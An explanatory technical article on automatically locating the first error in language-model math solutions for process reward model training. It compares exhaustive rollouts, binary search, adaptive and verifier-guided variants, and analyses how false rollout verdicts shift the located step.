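# Locating the first error in AI reasoning with binary search and tree search

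## First-error labels and the rollouts that produce them

Large language models solve mathematical problems by writing out their working line by line, then giving an answer. If the correct answer is known, a program can check the model's answer against it. This check does not locate the errors in a wrong solution, and it passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a second model that scores each line of the working. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions or to train the first model further.

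To train a PRM, developers need solutions with the first mistake marked. Human experts can mark it, but their time is expensive. Since the end of 2023, several research groups have automated the marking. They cut a solution off partway, let a model finish it many times, and count how often the finished versions reach the known answer. Two search methods try to make better use of these counts. *Binary search* tests a cut in the middle of a solution and keeps the half that must contain the mistake. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of partial solutions and uses the counts so far to choose where to sample next.

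### A wrong solution in five steps

A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each, burns 8 rolls, packs the rest in bags of 4 and sells every bag for 3 euros. How much money does she take? The correct answer is 39 euros. Suppose a model writes this:

1. Five trays of 12 make 60 rolls.
2. Without the 8 burnt ones, 52 rolls remain.
3. In bags of 4, 52 rolls fill 12 bags.
4. At 3 euros a bag, 12 bags bring in 36 euros.
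5. The answer is 36.

Each line is a *step*. The division of a solution into steps is a convention, and it limits how precisely an error can be located. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues, 2024) treats each line as a step, while other groups divide solutions at blank lines or after a set number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Some models break their text constantly and others hardly ever, so for *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to redraw the breaks and make each step a logically complete unit. Experts then marked the earliest errors.

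The problem together with the first *t* steps is a *prefix*, and the situation it represents is a *reasoning state*. The model that wrote the solution is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) explains the analogy, in which the policy takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step.

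The mistake is in step 3, since 52 divided by 4 is 13. The *first-error label* of this solution is 3. Steps 1 and 2 count as correct and step 3 as wrong. Steps 4 and 5 are harder to judge. Twelve bags at 3 euros bring in 36 euros, so the arithmetic in step 4 is correct even though the step is part of a wrong solution.

### Why the labels stop at the first mistake

Zheng and colleagues mark only the earliest error because whether later steps are correct can depend on what "correct" means. In their example, a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value.

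The convention predates that argument. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake in solutions to grade-school word problems. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct and every step from the mistake onwards incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied the method to competition problems on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their public dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators rated steps positive, negative or neutral, and in the phase that produced about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

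Lightman and colleagues give practical reasons for stopping at the first error. They wanted a clean comparison with training on final answers alone. Both kinds of supervision give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the position of the mistake. Labelling later steps would have given step supervision a further advantage. Stopping also keeps human labour comparable, because without an answer to check against, a person can only declare a solution wrong by finding a mistake in it.

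Labeling the prefix instead of the isolated step removes the ambiguity. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a prefix as erroneous once it contains a logical error, so every extension of an erroneous prefix is also erroneous. The position of the first error therefore determines the label of every prefix. In the baker's case, the first error is at step 3, so the prefixes ending at steps 1 and 2 are sound and those ending at steps 3, 4 and 5 are erroneous.

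A PRM can learn directly from that number. In the training objective that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, set out for supervised PRMs, the model receives credit for the probability it assigns to the labelled position *j*:

$$\log p(j) = \log P(\text{step } j \text{ wrong}) + \sum_{t<j} \log P(\text{step } t \text{ correct})$$

For the baker's solution, where *j* = 3, the sum rewards the PRM for accepting steps 1 and 2 and rejecting step 3. It does not include steps 4 and 5. If a solution has no error, the first term drops out and the sum runs over all the steps.

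### Counting rollouts

The automatic method replaces the annotator with a *completer*, a model that takes a prefix and finishes the solution. The completer is often the policy itself. One sampled completion, up to a final answer, is a *rollout*. The *success rate* of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the correct answer. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the method samples *k* rollouts and takes the *Monte Carlo estimate*:

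$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{\text{correct rollouts from step } t}{\text{all rollouts from step } t}$$

Suppose three rollouts start after step 2 of the baker's solution and end in 39, 36 and 39. Two of the three are correct, so the estimate for step 2 is 2/3, or about 0.67. Three more rollouts start after step 3, build on the 12 bags and all end in 36, so the estimate for step 3 is 0. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the tree-search method OmegaPRM, also uses 2/3 as its illustration.

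There are two common ways to turn the estimate into a training label. The *hard label* is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. The *soft label* is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. After step 2, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.67. After step 3, both are 0.

Early evidence suggests that whether soft or hard labels work better depends on how a PRM's step scores are combined into one score for the whole solution. Zihan Wang and colleagues trained PRMs from three base models on grade-school problems and tested each label type with two ways of combining scores. Soft labels gave higher accuracy with all three models when the solution's score was its highest step score (80.3% against 78.1% for the strongest model), but hard labels did better with all three when it was the lowest (79.2% against 77.8%).

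Later work on a larger scale favours the hard label once the data has been filtered. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled 3 million training examples with eight rollouts per step and at first found little difference between hard and soft labels. They then discarded the half of the data on which a language model acting as judge disagreed with the rollouts about the position of the error. On the remaining data, hard labels were clearly better. They explain this partly by the soft labels that correct steps can receive, which make it harder for a PRM to learn to separate good steps from bad ones. In the baker's example, step 2 is correct but gets a soft label of 0.67 because the completer sometimes slips afterwards. A fraction estimated from eight rollouts is also imprecise, with a standard error of about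 0.18 when the true success rate is one half.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cut-off for a positive label from 1/8 to 7/8 and saw results worsen as it rose, so they recommend labelling a step positive if any rollout succeeds. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies rollout labels to software testing, instead mostly judges a step by comparing its estimate with that of the preceding prefix. It uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for the first step and wherever the preceding estimate is zero. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still lists plain hard and soft labels as the two common strategies.

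### Rollouts at every step

The first groups to use rollout labels ran rollouts from every step of every solution. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter completer finish each solution eight times from each step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. They trained on hard labels, mainly because two special words for "has potential" and "no potential" let them use ordinary language-model training without changing the model.

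Zihan Wang and colleagues independently developed nearly the same procedure and called it Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). They used soft labels, tested on a programming dataset as well as on mathematics, and had the same model write the solutions and complete them. They describe using one model for both as the hardest case for the method, since a more capable completer would make the labels less noisy.

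Both procedures need *k* times *M* rollouts for a solution of *M* steps. The competition solutions in the MiPS experiments averaged 11 steps, so at eight rollouts per step, each solution needed about 88. If the 270,000 competition solutions in Math-Shepherd were about as long, labelling them took nearly 24 million rollouts. Early rollouts also take more compute, because one that starts after step 1 has to generate almost the whole solution, while one that starts near the end generates only a line or two. Peiyi Wang and colleagues list the cost of computing as a limitation of their method, though they put it well below the cost of human annotation.

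Much of that work is wasted if the aim is only to find the first error. In the baker's solution, rollouts after steps 4 and 5 add nothing once those after step 3 have all failed. Exhaustive labelling is now mainly a baseline that later methods try to improve on. Luo and colleagues used binary search to reduce the number of rollouts, which becomes proportional to the logarithm of *M*. Zhang and colleagues still ran rollouts step by step, but used the judging model as a second check to reduce noise. That filter kept only about 40% of a set of 860,000 labelled solutions.

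### Two meanings of "first error"

So far "first error" has meant two things. A step is *locally valid* if it is true and follows from what precedes it, whatever the final answer. A prefix is *recoverable* if the completer can still reach the correct answer from it. Human annotators mostly look for the first step that is not locally valid, while rollouts are used to find the first step after which the prefix is no longer recoverable.

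In the rollouts described above, both searches end at step 3. Now change one of them. After "52 rolls fill 12 bags", a rollout continues: "12 bags hold only 48 rolls, so the last 4 need another bag, which makes 13." It ends in 39. Suppose further that no rollout after step 4 recovers. The counts, invented for the example, are then:

| Prefix ends at | Is the last step locally valid? | Correct rollouts | Hard label |
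|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Yes | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Step 3 | No, 52 ÷ 4 is 13 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Step 4 | Unclear, but true of 12 bags | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The first locally invalid step is still step 3, but the rollouts put the first error at step 4, where the multiplication is correct.

Luo and colleagues connect the two meanings by assuming that, in logical reasoning and leaving false positives aside, a prefix should count as correct if any rollout from it is correct. This assumption fails when a false premise leads to the right answer, which often happens in practice. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' expert annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to problems from the two Olympiad-level sets. Each of these solutions reached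 the right answer after a wrong step, so the prefix ending at that step was recoverable, at least for the model that wrote it. The gap between the two meanings is therefore widest on hard problems.

Conversely, a prefix of entirely true steps can have a success rate near zero because the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. Unlike local validity, which depends only on the text, recoverability also depends on which model does the completing, and its measured value depends on how many attempts that model gets.

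Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between a strict PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, and a *value model*, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. On their account, training a PRM on rollout labels teaches it to predict success, as a value model does. Their tests of ways to combine step scores fit this account. When ranking whole solutions, PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judging model worked best with the product or the minimum of the step scores. PRMs trained on rollout labels did better with the last step's score alone, as one would expect if each score predicts the outcome from all the steps so far.

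Some definitions mix the two meanings. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if it had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Recent work tends to choose one meaning explicitly. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026), which studies models that call external tools while they reason, targets the first irrecoverable step. Its reference labels come from repeated completions of failed competition solutions. The method found the reference step in 66.8% of cases, against 32.6% for a random guess. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also measures success rates, and notes that a checker of local validity may flag a different step in long solutions that revise earlier work. It sets the success-rate cut-off at 0.1 so that one lucky rollout in 16 does not count as recovery.

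*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses "recoverable" in a related but different sense. It calls a failure locally recoverable if a fresh continuation from the last valid prefix before the mistake reaches the correct answer. By that definition, the baker's failure is recoverable on either set of rollouts, since two of the three that start after step 2 succeed. This shows that the policy could have avoided the mistake. Here, "recoverable prefix" refers to whether the policy can repair the mistake after writing it down.

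Standards for local validity also differ. *LeanPRM* (2026), which checks steps by translating them into the proof language Lean, labels the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only when it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on their test set to this difference, but does not test this directly. Trained experts also disagree when given the same instructions. On the harder of the two Olympiad-level sets, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the erroneous solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Across the whole project, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators did not agree.

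A search guided by rollouts uses the second meaning, recoverability, so it can find errors in the first sense only where the two meanings agree. Within that limit, the value of search depends on how much more labelled data it yields than exhaustive rollouts for the same amount of computing, and on its *coverage*, the share of relevant reasoning states and error types that appears in the labelled data. Every rollout is a sample from some model, so a method that uses less computing to label what the policy usually writes may still leave its rarer lines of reasoning, and the mistakes in them, unlabelled.

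## Binary search on one wrong solution

Binary search avoids most rollouts because each prefix of a wrong solution extends the shorter ones. If every rollout from one prefix fails because the solution has already gone wrong, rollouts from longer prefixes should fail too. If a rollout succeeds, the shorter prefixes don't need testing. Luo and colleagues use binary search inside OmegaPRM's tree search, but it also works alone on a single solution.

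### The procedure

Two conditions must hold at the start. The completer must be able to solve the problem from scratch, so that the bare problem is recoverable, and the final answer of the solution must be wrong. Luo and colleagues screen for suitable problems by running 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 training problems and discarding those with no correct answer or no wrong one. The search on a solution of *M* steps then runs as follows:

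1. Place a left marker at step 0 (the bare problem) and a right marker at step *M*.
2. Choose the step *m* halfway between the markers, rounding down.
3. Sample *k* rollouts from the prefix that ends at step *m*.
4. If at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, move the left marker to *m*. If none does, move the right marker to *m*.
5. Repeat from point 2 until the markers are next to each other. The step at the right marker is the first error.

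After every test, the left marker is at a prefix from which the completer has succeeded. The right marker is either at a prefix from which all rollouts failed or at the end of the wrong solution. The search therefore always ends at a point where success changes to failure. For that point to be the first error, the solution must contain only one such point.

For logical errors this follows from the definition that Jia and colleagues use, in which every extension of an erroneous prefix is erroneous. A similar argument covers success rates. A completer that starts after step *t* may happen to write the solution's own step *t* + 1, so the true success rates satisfy

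$$p_t \ge P(\text{step } t+1 \mid \text{prefix } t)\; p_{t+1}$$

If the success rate after step *t* is zero, it must also be zero after step *t* + 1, provided the completer has some chance of writing that step. Estimates from a handful of rollouts can still be zero after one step and positive after the next, but Luo and colleagues assume in their description of the search that no test gives a wrong result.

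Their worked example has eight steps:

| Test | Markers before | Prefix ends at | Estimate | Markers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 8 | Step 4 | 0.25 | 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | Step 6 | 0.5 | 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 6 and 8 | Step 7 | 0 | 6 and 7 |

The first error is at step 7. The estimate rises between steps 4 and 6, but this does not affect the search, which only checks whether an estimate is above zero.

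The search tests only three prefixes. The labels for steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 (correct) and step 8 (wrong) are inferred from their position relative to the tested prefixes. This is enough for hard labels, but soft labels require a measured fraction for each prefix, so a developer who wants them would need more rollouts for the untested ones.

With the rollout counts from the original example, the search on the baker's solution first tests step 2, where two of three rollouts succeed, and then step 3, where none do. It needs two tests, while a scan from the left would need three.

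### Counting tests, rollouts and tokens

A solution of *M* steps has *M* possible positions for the first error, and each test halves the number that remain. After *n* tests about *M*/2ⁿ are left, so the search ends when *n* reaches log₂ *M*, rounded up if necessary. At *k* rollouts per test, the comparison with exhaustive labelling is

$$k \log_2 M \quad \text{against} \quad kM$$

With 16 pieces and eight rollouts per test, binary search needs four tests and 32 rollouts, and exhaustive labelling needs 128 rollouts.

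Comparing binary search with exhaustive labelling overstates its advantage, because a left-to-right scan can also stop at the first prefix from which all rollouts fail. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the 16 pieces, the scan needs 8.4 tests on average, which reduces binary search's advantage from a factor of four to about two. The scan needs fewer tests than binary search when the error is in one of the first three pieces, and the same number when it is in the fourth. On five-step solutions, binary search saves little, averaging 2.4 tests compared with 2.8 for the scan.

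Because early rollouts are longer than late ones, two searches with the same number of rollouts can generate very different amounts of text. Suppose the 16 pieces are equally long and every rollout is as long as the text it replaces. If the error is in the last piece, binary search tests the prefixes ending at pieces 8, 12, 14 and 15, and its 32 rollouts generate 120 pieces of text. If the error is in the first piece, it tests pieces 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the same number of rollouts generates 392. On the same assumptions, the averages over all error positions are:

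| Method | Tests | Rollouts | Pieces generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prefix | 16 | 128 | 960 |
| Scan that stops at the first error | 8.4 | 68 | 680 |
| Binary search | 4 | 32 | 256 |

Compared with the stopping scan, binary search reduces the amount of generated text by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of rollouts, because the scan always starts with the shortest prefixes, which need the longest rollouts.

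### Costs measured on 800 solutions

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced a labelling method called EpicPRM in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They used a stopping scan, plain binary search and their own adaptive version to locate the first error in 800 wrong solutions to competition problems, and measured the computation each method needed. Solutions in their dataset average about ten steps. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals.

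| Method | Prefixes tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Rollouts per test | Tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right scan | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.67M | 50 | 365 |
| Plain binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.52M | 51 | 318 |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.30M | 28 | 388 |

Plain binary search needed 3.3 tests per solution, which matches log₂ 10, and the scan needed 5.3. Testing every prefix would have taken about 8,000 tests in total, so binary search used about two thirds fewer tests than exhaustive labelling but only 38% fewer than the scan. It used 45% fewer tokens than the scan, a larger saving than in tests because its rollouts are shorter on average.

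The adaptive version adjusts two things to the problem's difficulty, which Sun and colleagues estimate from rollouts that start from the problem alone. The first is where the search starts. In 22,000 wrong solutions, they found that first errors tend to come earlier on harder problems. If the estimated success rate rounds to 0 or 0.1, the first test is therefore a quarter of the solution's length before the middle. If it rounds to 0.6 or more, the first test is a quarter of the length after the middle. For rates in between, the first test is at the middle. Every later test is at the middle of the remaining range.

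The other change is the number of rollouts, which was fixed at 48 per test in the scan and the plain binary search. The adaptive version starts with 16 rollouts on the bare problem and adds more until ten have succeeded, up to a limit of 72. It then uses the resulting number to test each prefix of that problem. A problem the completer solves two thirds of the time needs only 16 rollouts per test, while one it solves a fifth of the time needs about 50.

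Almost all of the extra saving comes from the rollout rule, which cut the number of rollouts per test from 51 to 28. The adaptive version also made 81 fewer tests than plain binary search, but at 51 rollouts each, those tests account for about 4,100 of the 63,400 rollouts saved, or between 6% and 7%. The saving is smaller in tokens (36%) than in rollouts (47%) because the adaptive version's rollouts are the longest of the three. One likely reason is that hard problems get the most rollouts and tend to have long solutions.

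Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point makes little difference on their data, because plain binary search already finishes most ten-step solutions in fewer than four tests. They expect a noticeable benefit on longer solutions, but there is little reason to expect this, because the rule moves only the first test. Starting a quarter of the way in saves one later test if the error is in the first quarter and adds about 0.6 of a test if it is not. Even if half of all errors were in the first quarter, the average saving would be about 0.2 tests per solution, however long the solution. A guess at the error's position would have to narrow the range much further to make a noticeable difference.

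How many rollouts the adaptive version saves also depends on the baseline. The baseline here uses a fixed 48 rollouts per test, six times as many as Luo and colleagues use. At eight rollouts per test, the 2,620 tests of plain binary search would have taken about 21,000 rollouts, less than a third of the adaptive total, though with less reliable verdicts. The comparison therefore supports varying the number of rollouts when the alternative is a large fixed number per test, but it doesn't show that the adaptive version needs the fewest rollouts to label a solution.

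### How many rollouts to run

The best number of rollouts depends on what the labels are for. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) set the number separately for each prefix. They start with six rollouts and add more while the estimated success rate remains uncertain, up to a maximum of 32. Prefixes with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. They compare this method with a fixed scheme that uses 16 rollouts for every prefix.

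This allocation suits soft labels, because a fraction near one half is the hardest to measure precisely, but it suits binary search less well. Binary search needs only one success to classify a prefix as recoverable, and a prefix with a success rate of one half usually produces one within the first two or three rollouts. Prefixes with success rates close to zero are the hardest to classify.

If only the position of the error matters, a test can stop at its first success. In the eight-step example, suppose the estimates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0 are the true success rates and the limit is eight rollouts per test. Stopping early would then take about 14 rollouts on average instead of 24, including eight at step 7, where no rollout succeeds. However, the rollouts must run one after another or in small batches, and the plain fraction of successes no longer gives an unbiased soft label.

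Storing the counts also helps when the number of rollouts varies. An estimate of 0.25 may come from 4 successes in 16 rollouts or from 18 in 72, and the second is much more reliable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating a small set of rollouts could give a different count, so a PRM trained to match the bare fraction may learn sampling noise. The paper proposes treating the label as a number of successes out of a number of trials.

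With a fixed number of rollouts, running more on each solution means labeling fewer solutions. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), which labels solutions by rollouts at each step, describes this as a trade-off between more training data and more accurate labels. It suggests that more solutions make the data more diverse, so the PRM tolerates slightly less accurate labels. If so, a developer might do better to label more solutions than to run dozens of rollouts per test.

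### Where to cut the solution

Dividing the solution into shorter steps locates the error more precisely. Doubling the number of steps adds only one test to a binary search, but doubles the work of labelling every step.

Luo and colleagues ignore line breaks and count any run of consecutive tokens as a step. They aim for 16 pieces per solution because they found that most solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd have fewer than 20 steps. The size of a piece is the average solution length divided by 16, and the search stops once the remaining stretch is shorter than one piece. A solution of average length therefore takes about four tests, and one twice as long takes about five.

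They chose this method after noticing that many of Math-Shepherd's steps were not coherent units, and they suspect that a PRM does not need meaningful cuts. In support, they report that the lengths of their pieces are distributed similarly to those of steps cut by rule. Similar lengths don't show whether a PRM learns equally well from pieces that begin or end in the middle of a thought. In the baker's solution, a cut by token count could fall after "52 rolls fill". That prefix is still sound, so the search would assign the error to a piece that begins with "12 bags" and might continue into the multiplication of step 4.

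Some evidence supports cutting at natural breaks. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) study where to interrupt a failed solution so that the model can still correct it. They allow cuts only at paragraph breaks, partly to limit the number of candidates, and find that the model is less certain of its next token there than elsewhere, which gives rollouts more room to diverge. A completer that starts mid-sentence may just finish the sentence as the original solution did. This suggests that tests at paragraph breaks would be more informative, but Jeon and colleagues did not compare first-error labels from cuts at paragraph breaks with those from cuts elsewhere.

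The benefit of binary search depends on the number of steps, which varies widely between datasets. Ma and colleagues report that solutions in their data average 11 steps of 65 tokens each, compared with six or seven steps of 32 to 46 tokens in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. Sun and colleagues find that solutions in those two older datasets cluster around five steps. At that length, a stopping scan takes little more computation than binary search and is simpler to run.

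### When waiting costs more than rollouts

Binary search cannot choose its second prefix until the first test is finished. For a solution split into 16 pieces, it needs four consecutive rounds of rollouts, while exhaustive labelling can run all its rollouts at once if there is enough hardware. The delay hardly matters for a large dataset, because the same machines can work on thousands of other solutions while they wait. It matters more when someone needs the label for one solution quickly, or when there are too few solutions to keep the hardware busy.

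One intermediate option is to test three evenly spaced prefixes at once. This divides the remaining range into four parts, so two rounds are enough for 16 pieces. At eight rollouts per test, the six tests take 48 rollouts, which is 50% more than binary search, but they need only half as many rounds.

Jeon and colleagues tested evenly spaced prefixes instead of using binary search. They took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested ten prefixes of each solution with 16 rollouts each, or 160 per solution. Binary search could have located the failure among ten positions in at most four tests, or 64 rollouts, but even spacing shows how the success rate changes along the whole solution. In the examples they plot, the rate is high for early prefixes, falls sharply and then stays low, which is the pattern binary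 search needs. A binary search that tests only three or four prefixes can easily miss a departure from this pattern, such as a recovery after the success rate falls to zero. Testing a sample of solutions at even spacing is therefore a useful check before running binary search on a new model or type of problem.

### Letting a verifier propose the error

A trained PRM can replace most of the search by predicting the first error. *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to improve models of up to two billion parameters over several rounds of training. Its PRM, called the verifier, scores every step of a solution, and the step whose score drops most from the previous step's is the proposed first error. The policy then runs rollouts from only two prefixes, one ending just before the proposed step and one ending with it.

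If rollouts succeed from the shorter prefix and all fail from the longer one, they confirm the proposed error. If rollouts succeed from both, the error must come later, and if they fail from both, it must come earlier. In these two cases, Chen and colleagues correct only the label of the step they just tested and keep the verifier's other labels. This moves the proposed error by one step, and the new location may still be wrong. Binary search would continue until it found the boundary.

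The check takes two tests for a solution of any length, while binary search takes log₂ *M*. In an example from Chen and colleagues, with 10,000 problems and ten eight-step solutions to each, step-by-step labelling needs 800,000 tests, binary search about 300,000 and their method 200,000. On grade-school mathematics and short programming tasks, they measured that their method used between a third and a half of the computing operations and time of step-by-step labelling. Its advantage over binary search was smaller: it was more efficient with a model of half a billion parameters, but comparable or slightly better with a model of one billion. Grade-school problems typically take two to eight steps, so binary search seldom needs more than three tests. The gap should widen on longer solutions, which they did not test.

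The verifier's guesses are also often wrong. Across three models and several rounds of training, the labels it proposed failed the rollout check in 51% to 61% of cases in mathematics and 63% to 78% in programming. At these rates, continuing the search after each failed check until it found the true boundary would lose most of the saving on short solutions. With a verifier that is right half the time, searching an eight-step solution would take about three tests on average, the same as plain binary search.

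The verifier's guesses still help with training. When Chen and colleagues corrected randomly chosen steps instead of those the verifier proposed, the final accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 41.6% to 40.9% for one model and from 34.2% to 31.7% for another. The method also depends on binary search to get started, because the verifier must be trained before it can propose steps, and for the first round they trained it on labels from the binary search of Luo and colleagues.

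## How errors in the rollout test move the located step

Binary search treats every test result as correct. If one result is wrong, the search can discard the part of the solution that contains the error, and later tests won't check that part again. The risk depends on how often the completer reaches the right answer from a prefix without mistakes and from a prefix that contains one.

### Two kinds of false verdict

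Call a prefix *sound* if all its steps are locally valid and *flawed* if at least one is not. Under the usual rule, a prefix passes the test if any of *k* rollouts reaches the correct answer. Suppose a rollout from a sound prefix succeeds with probability *p*. The prefix fails the test only if all *k* rollouts fail:

$$P(\text{sound prefix fails}) = (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a rollout from a flawed prefix still reaches the correct answer with probability *r*, usually because the completer repairs the mistake. One such rollout is enough for a pass:

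$$P(\text{flawed prefix passes}) = 1-(1-r)^k$$

For a hard problem with *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, the formulas give:

| Rollouts per test | Sound prefix fails | Flawed prefix passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 19% |
| 8 | 43% | 34% |
| 16 | 19% | 56% |
| 32 | 3% | 81% |

Under the rule that any success counts, more rollouts make sound prefixes fail less often but flawed prefixes pass more often. No number of rollouts works well here. The two error rates add up to at least 74%, a minimum reached at about 13 rollouts. Judging by coin toss would give 100%. On an easier problem with *p* = 0.5, a sound prefix fails all eight rollouts only 0.4% of the time, so almost all the wrong verdicts come from flawed prefixes that pass.

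A flawed prefix that passes the test is recoverable, so the result is wrong only if the test is meant to measure local validity. Extra rollouts therefore make the labels reflect recoverability more accurately, but on problems where the completer often repairs mistakes, they also move the labels further from what a human annotator would mark.

Both formulas assume that the reference answer is right. If it is wrong, a rollout that solves the problem correctly counts as a failure, and running more rollouts doesn't help. In *OR-PRM*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a PRM for operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. They found serious errors in the final answers of more than 30% of the samples in one industrial dataset.

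### What one false verdict does to an eight-step solution

Take a wrong solution of eight steps in which step 6 is the first invalid one. Binary search tests step 4 first, and the later tests depend on the results:

| False verdict | Test results in order | Located step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 4 passes, step 6 fails, step 5 passes | 6 |
| Step 4 fails | Step 4 fails, step 2 passes, step 3 passes | 4 |
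| Step 6 passes | Step 4 passes, step 6 passes, step 7 fails | 7 |

In the second row, the false failure at step 4 discards steps 5 to 8, which include the error. The remaining tests are all correct, so the search ends at step 4. If the later tests are correct, a false failure at step *m* puts the label on *m*, and a false pass at *m* puts it on *m* + 1. A false failure therefore marks a sound step as wrong in the training data, and a false pass marks an invalid step as correct.

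If every sound prefix of this solution has a success rate of 0.1 and every flawed one a rate of 0.05, the label falls as follows:

| Rollouts per test | Too early | Correct step | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| 16 | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 78% |

Increasing the rollouts from 8 to 32 makes the search slightly less likely to find the right step and shifts most of its mistakes from too early to too late. A left-to-right scan does worse on this solution at eight rollouts. It must pass five sound prefixes, each with a 43% chance of failing the test, so it reaches step 6 in 6% of cases. Binary search tests two of those prefixes. On problems that the completer seldom solves, running fewer tests therefore improves the labels as well as saving computation.

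### Where the shifts occur in practice

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these shifts on the 3,400 expert-labelled solutions of ProcessBench. They used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as completers and ran eight rollouts per step. They also sampled 16 full solutions to each problem to estimate how often each completer could solve it from scratch.

Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved, as the first formula predicts. Labels that came too late clustered on problems the stronger Qwen completer usually solved, where it can also repair other models' mistakes, but were spread more evenly with a Llama completer. On problems that a completer solved at least three quarters of the time, most misplaced labels were late, and small shifts were more common than large ones. Ding and colleagues attribute the small shifts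 to errors accumulating until the completer can no longer repair the solution.

By that measure, 56.2% of the plain rollout labels from Llama-3.1-8B were noisy, as were 51.8% of those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model that is better at mathematics produced only slightly cleaner labels, which makes sense if a stronger completer has both a higher *p* and a higher *r*.

### A threshold relative to the bare problem

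One remedy is to require more than a single success. In their EpicPRM method, Sun and colleagues compare the estimate for each prefix with the estimate for the bare problem, and count the prefix as wrong if

$$\frac{\hat{p}_t}{\hat{p}_0} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

They average the estimates of two completers from different model families to reduce the effect of each one's weaknesses. In the baker's solution, suppose the completer solves the bare problem two times in three, which sets the threshold at 1/3. In the version where one of three rollouts corrects the miscounted bags, step 3 has an estimate of exactly 1/3 and counts as wrong. The label therefore moves from step 4 back to step 3, where a human would put it.

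To choose the threshold, Sun and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K. Some steps that humans had marked wrong still had at least one successful rollout. As the ratio rose, correct steps became more common and incorrect ones rarer. Their experts chose a threshold of one half after checking random samples. However, Sun and colleagues report that any threshold between 0 and 1 separated correct steps from incorrect ones better than treating a step as correct if any rollout succeeds.

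A threshold only helps with enough rollouts. Suppose the bare problem and all sound prefixes have a success rate of 0.2 and flawed prefixes have 0.05, so the threshold is 0.1. With 48 rollouts, a flawed prefix passes the threshold 9% of the time, compared with 91% under the any-success rule. However, a sound prefix now fails 2.5% of the time instead of almost never. With eight rollouts, one success gives an estimate of 0.125, which is above the threshold, so the two rules give identical labels.

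The rollouts needed grow quickly as the problem gets harder. Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*, study how many samples it takes to decide whether a value in a tree exceeds a threshold. For a single node with success rate *p*, threshold *θ* and permitted error rate *δ*, their lower bound comes to roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d(p,\theta)}, \qquad d(p,\theta) = p\ln\frac{p}{\theta} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\theta}$$

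The bound is exact only as *δ* approaches zero, so it is a rough guide at typical error rates. At *δ* = 0.05, a prefix with a success rate of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3 needs about 16 rollouts. A prefix with a success rate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1 needs about 67, even though the success rate is twice the threshold in both cases.

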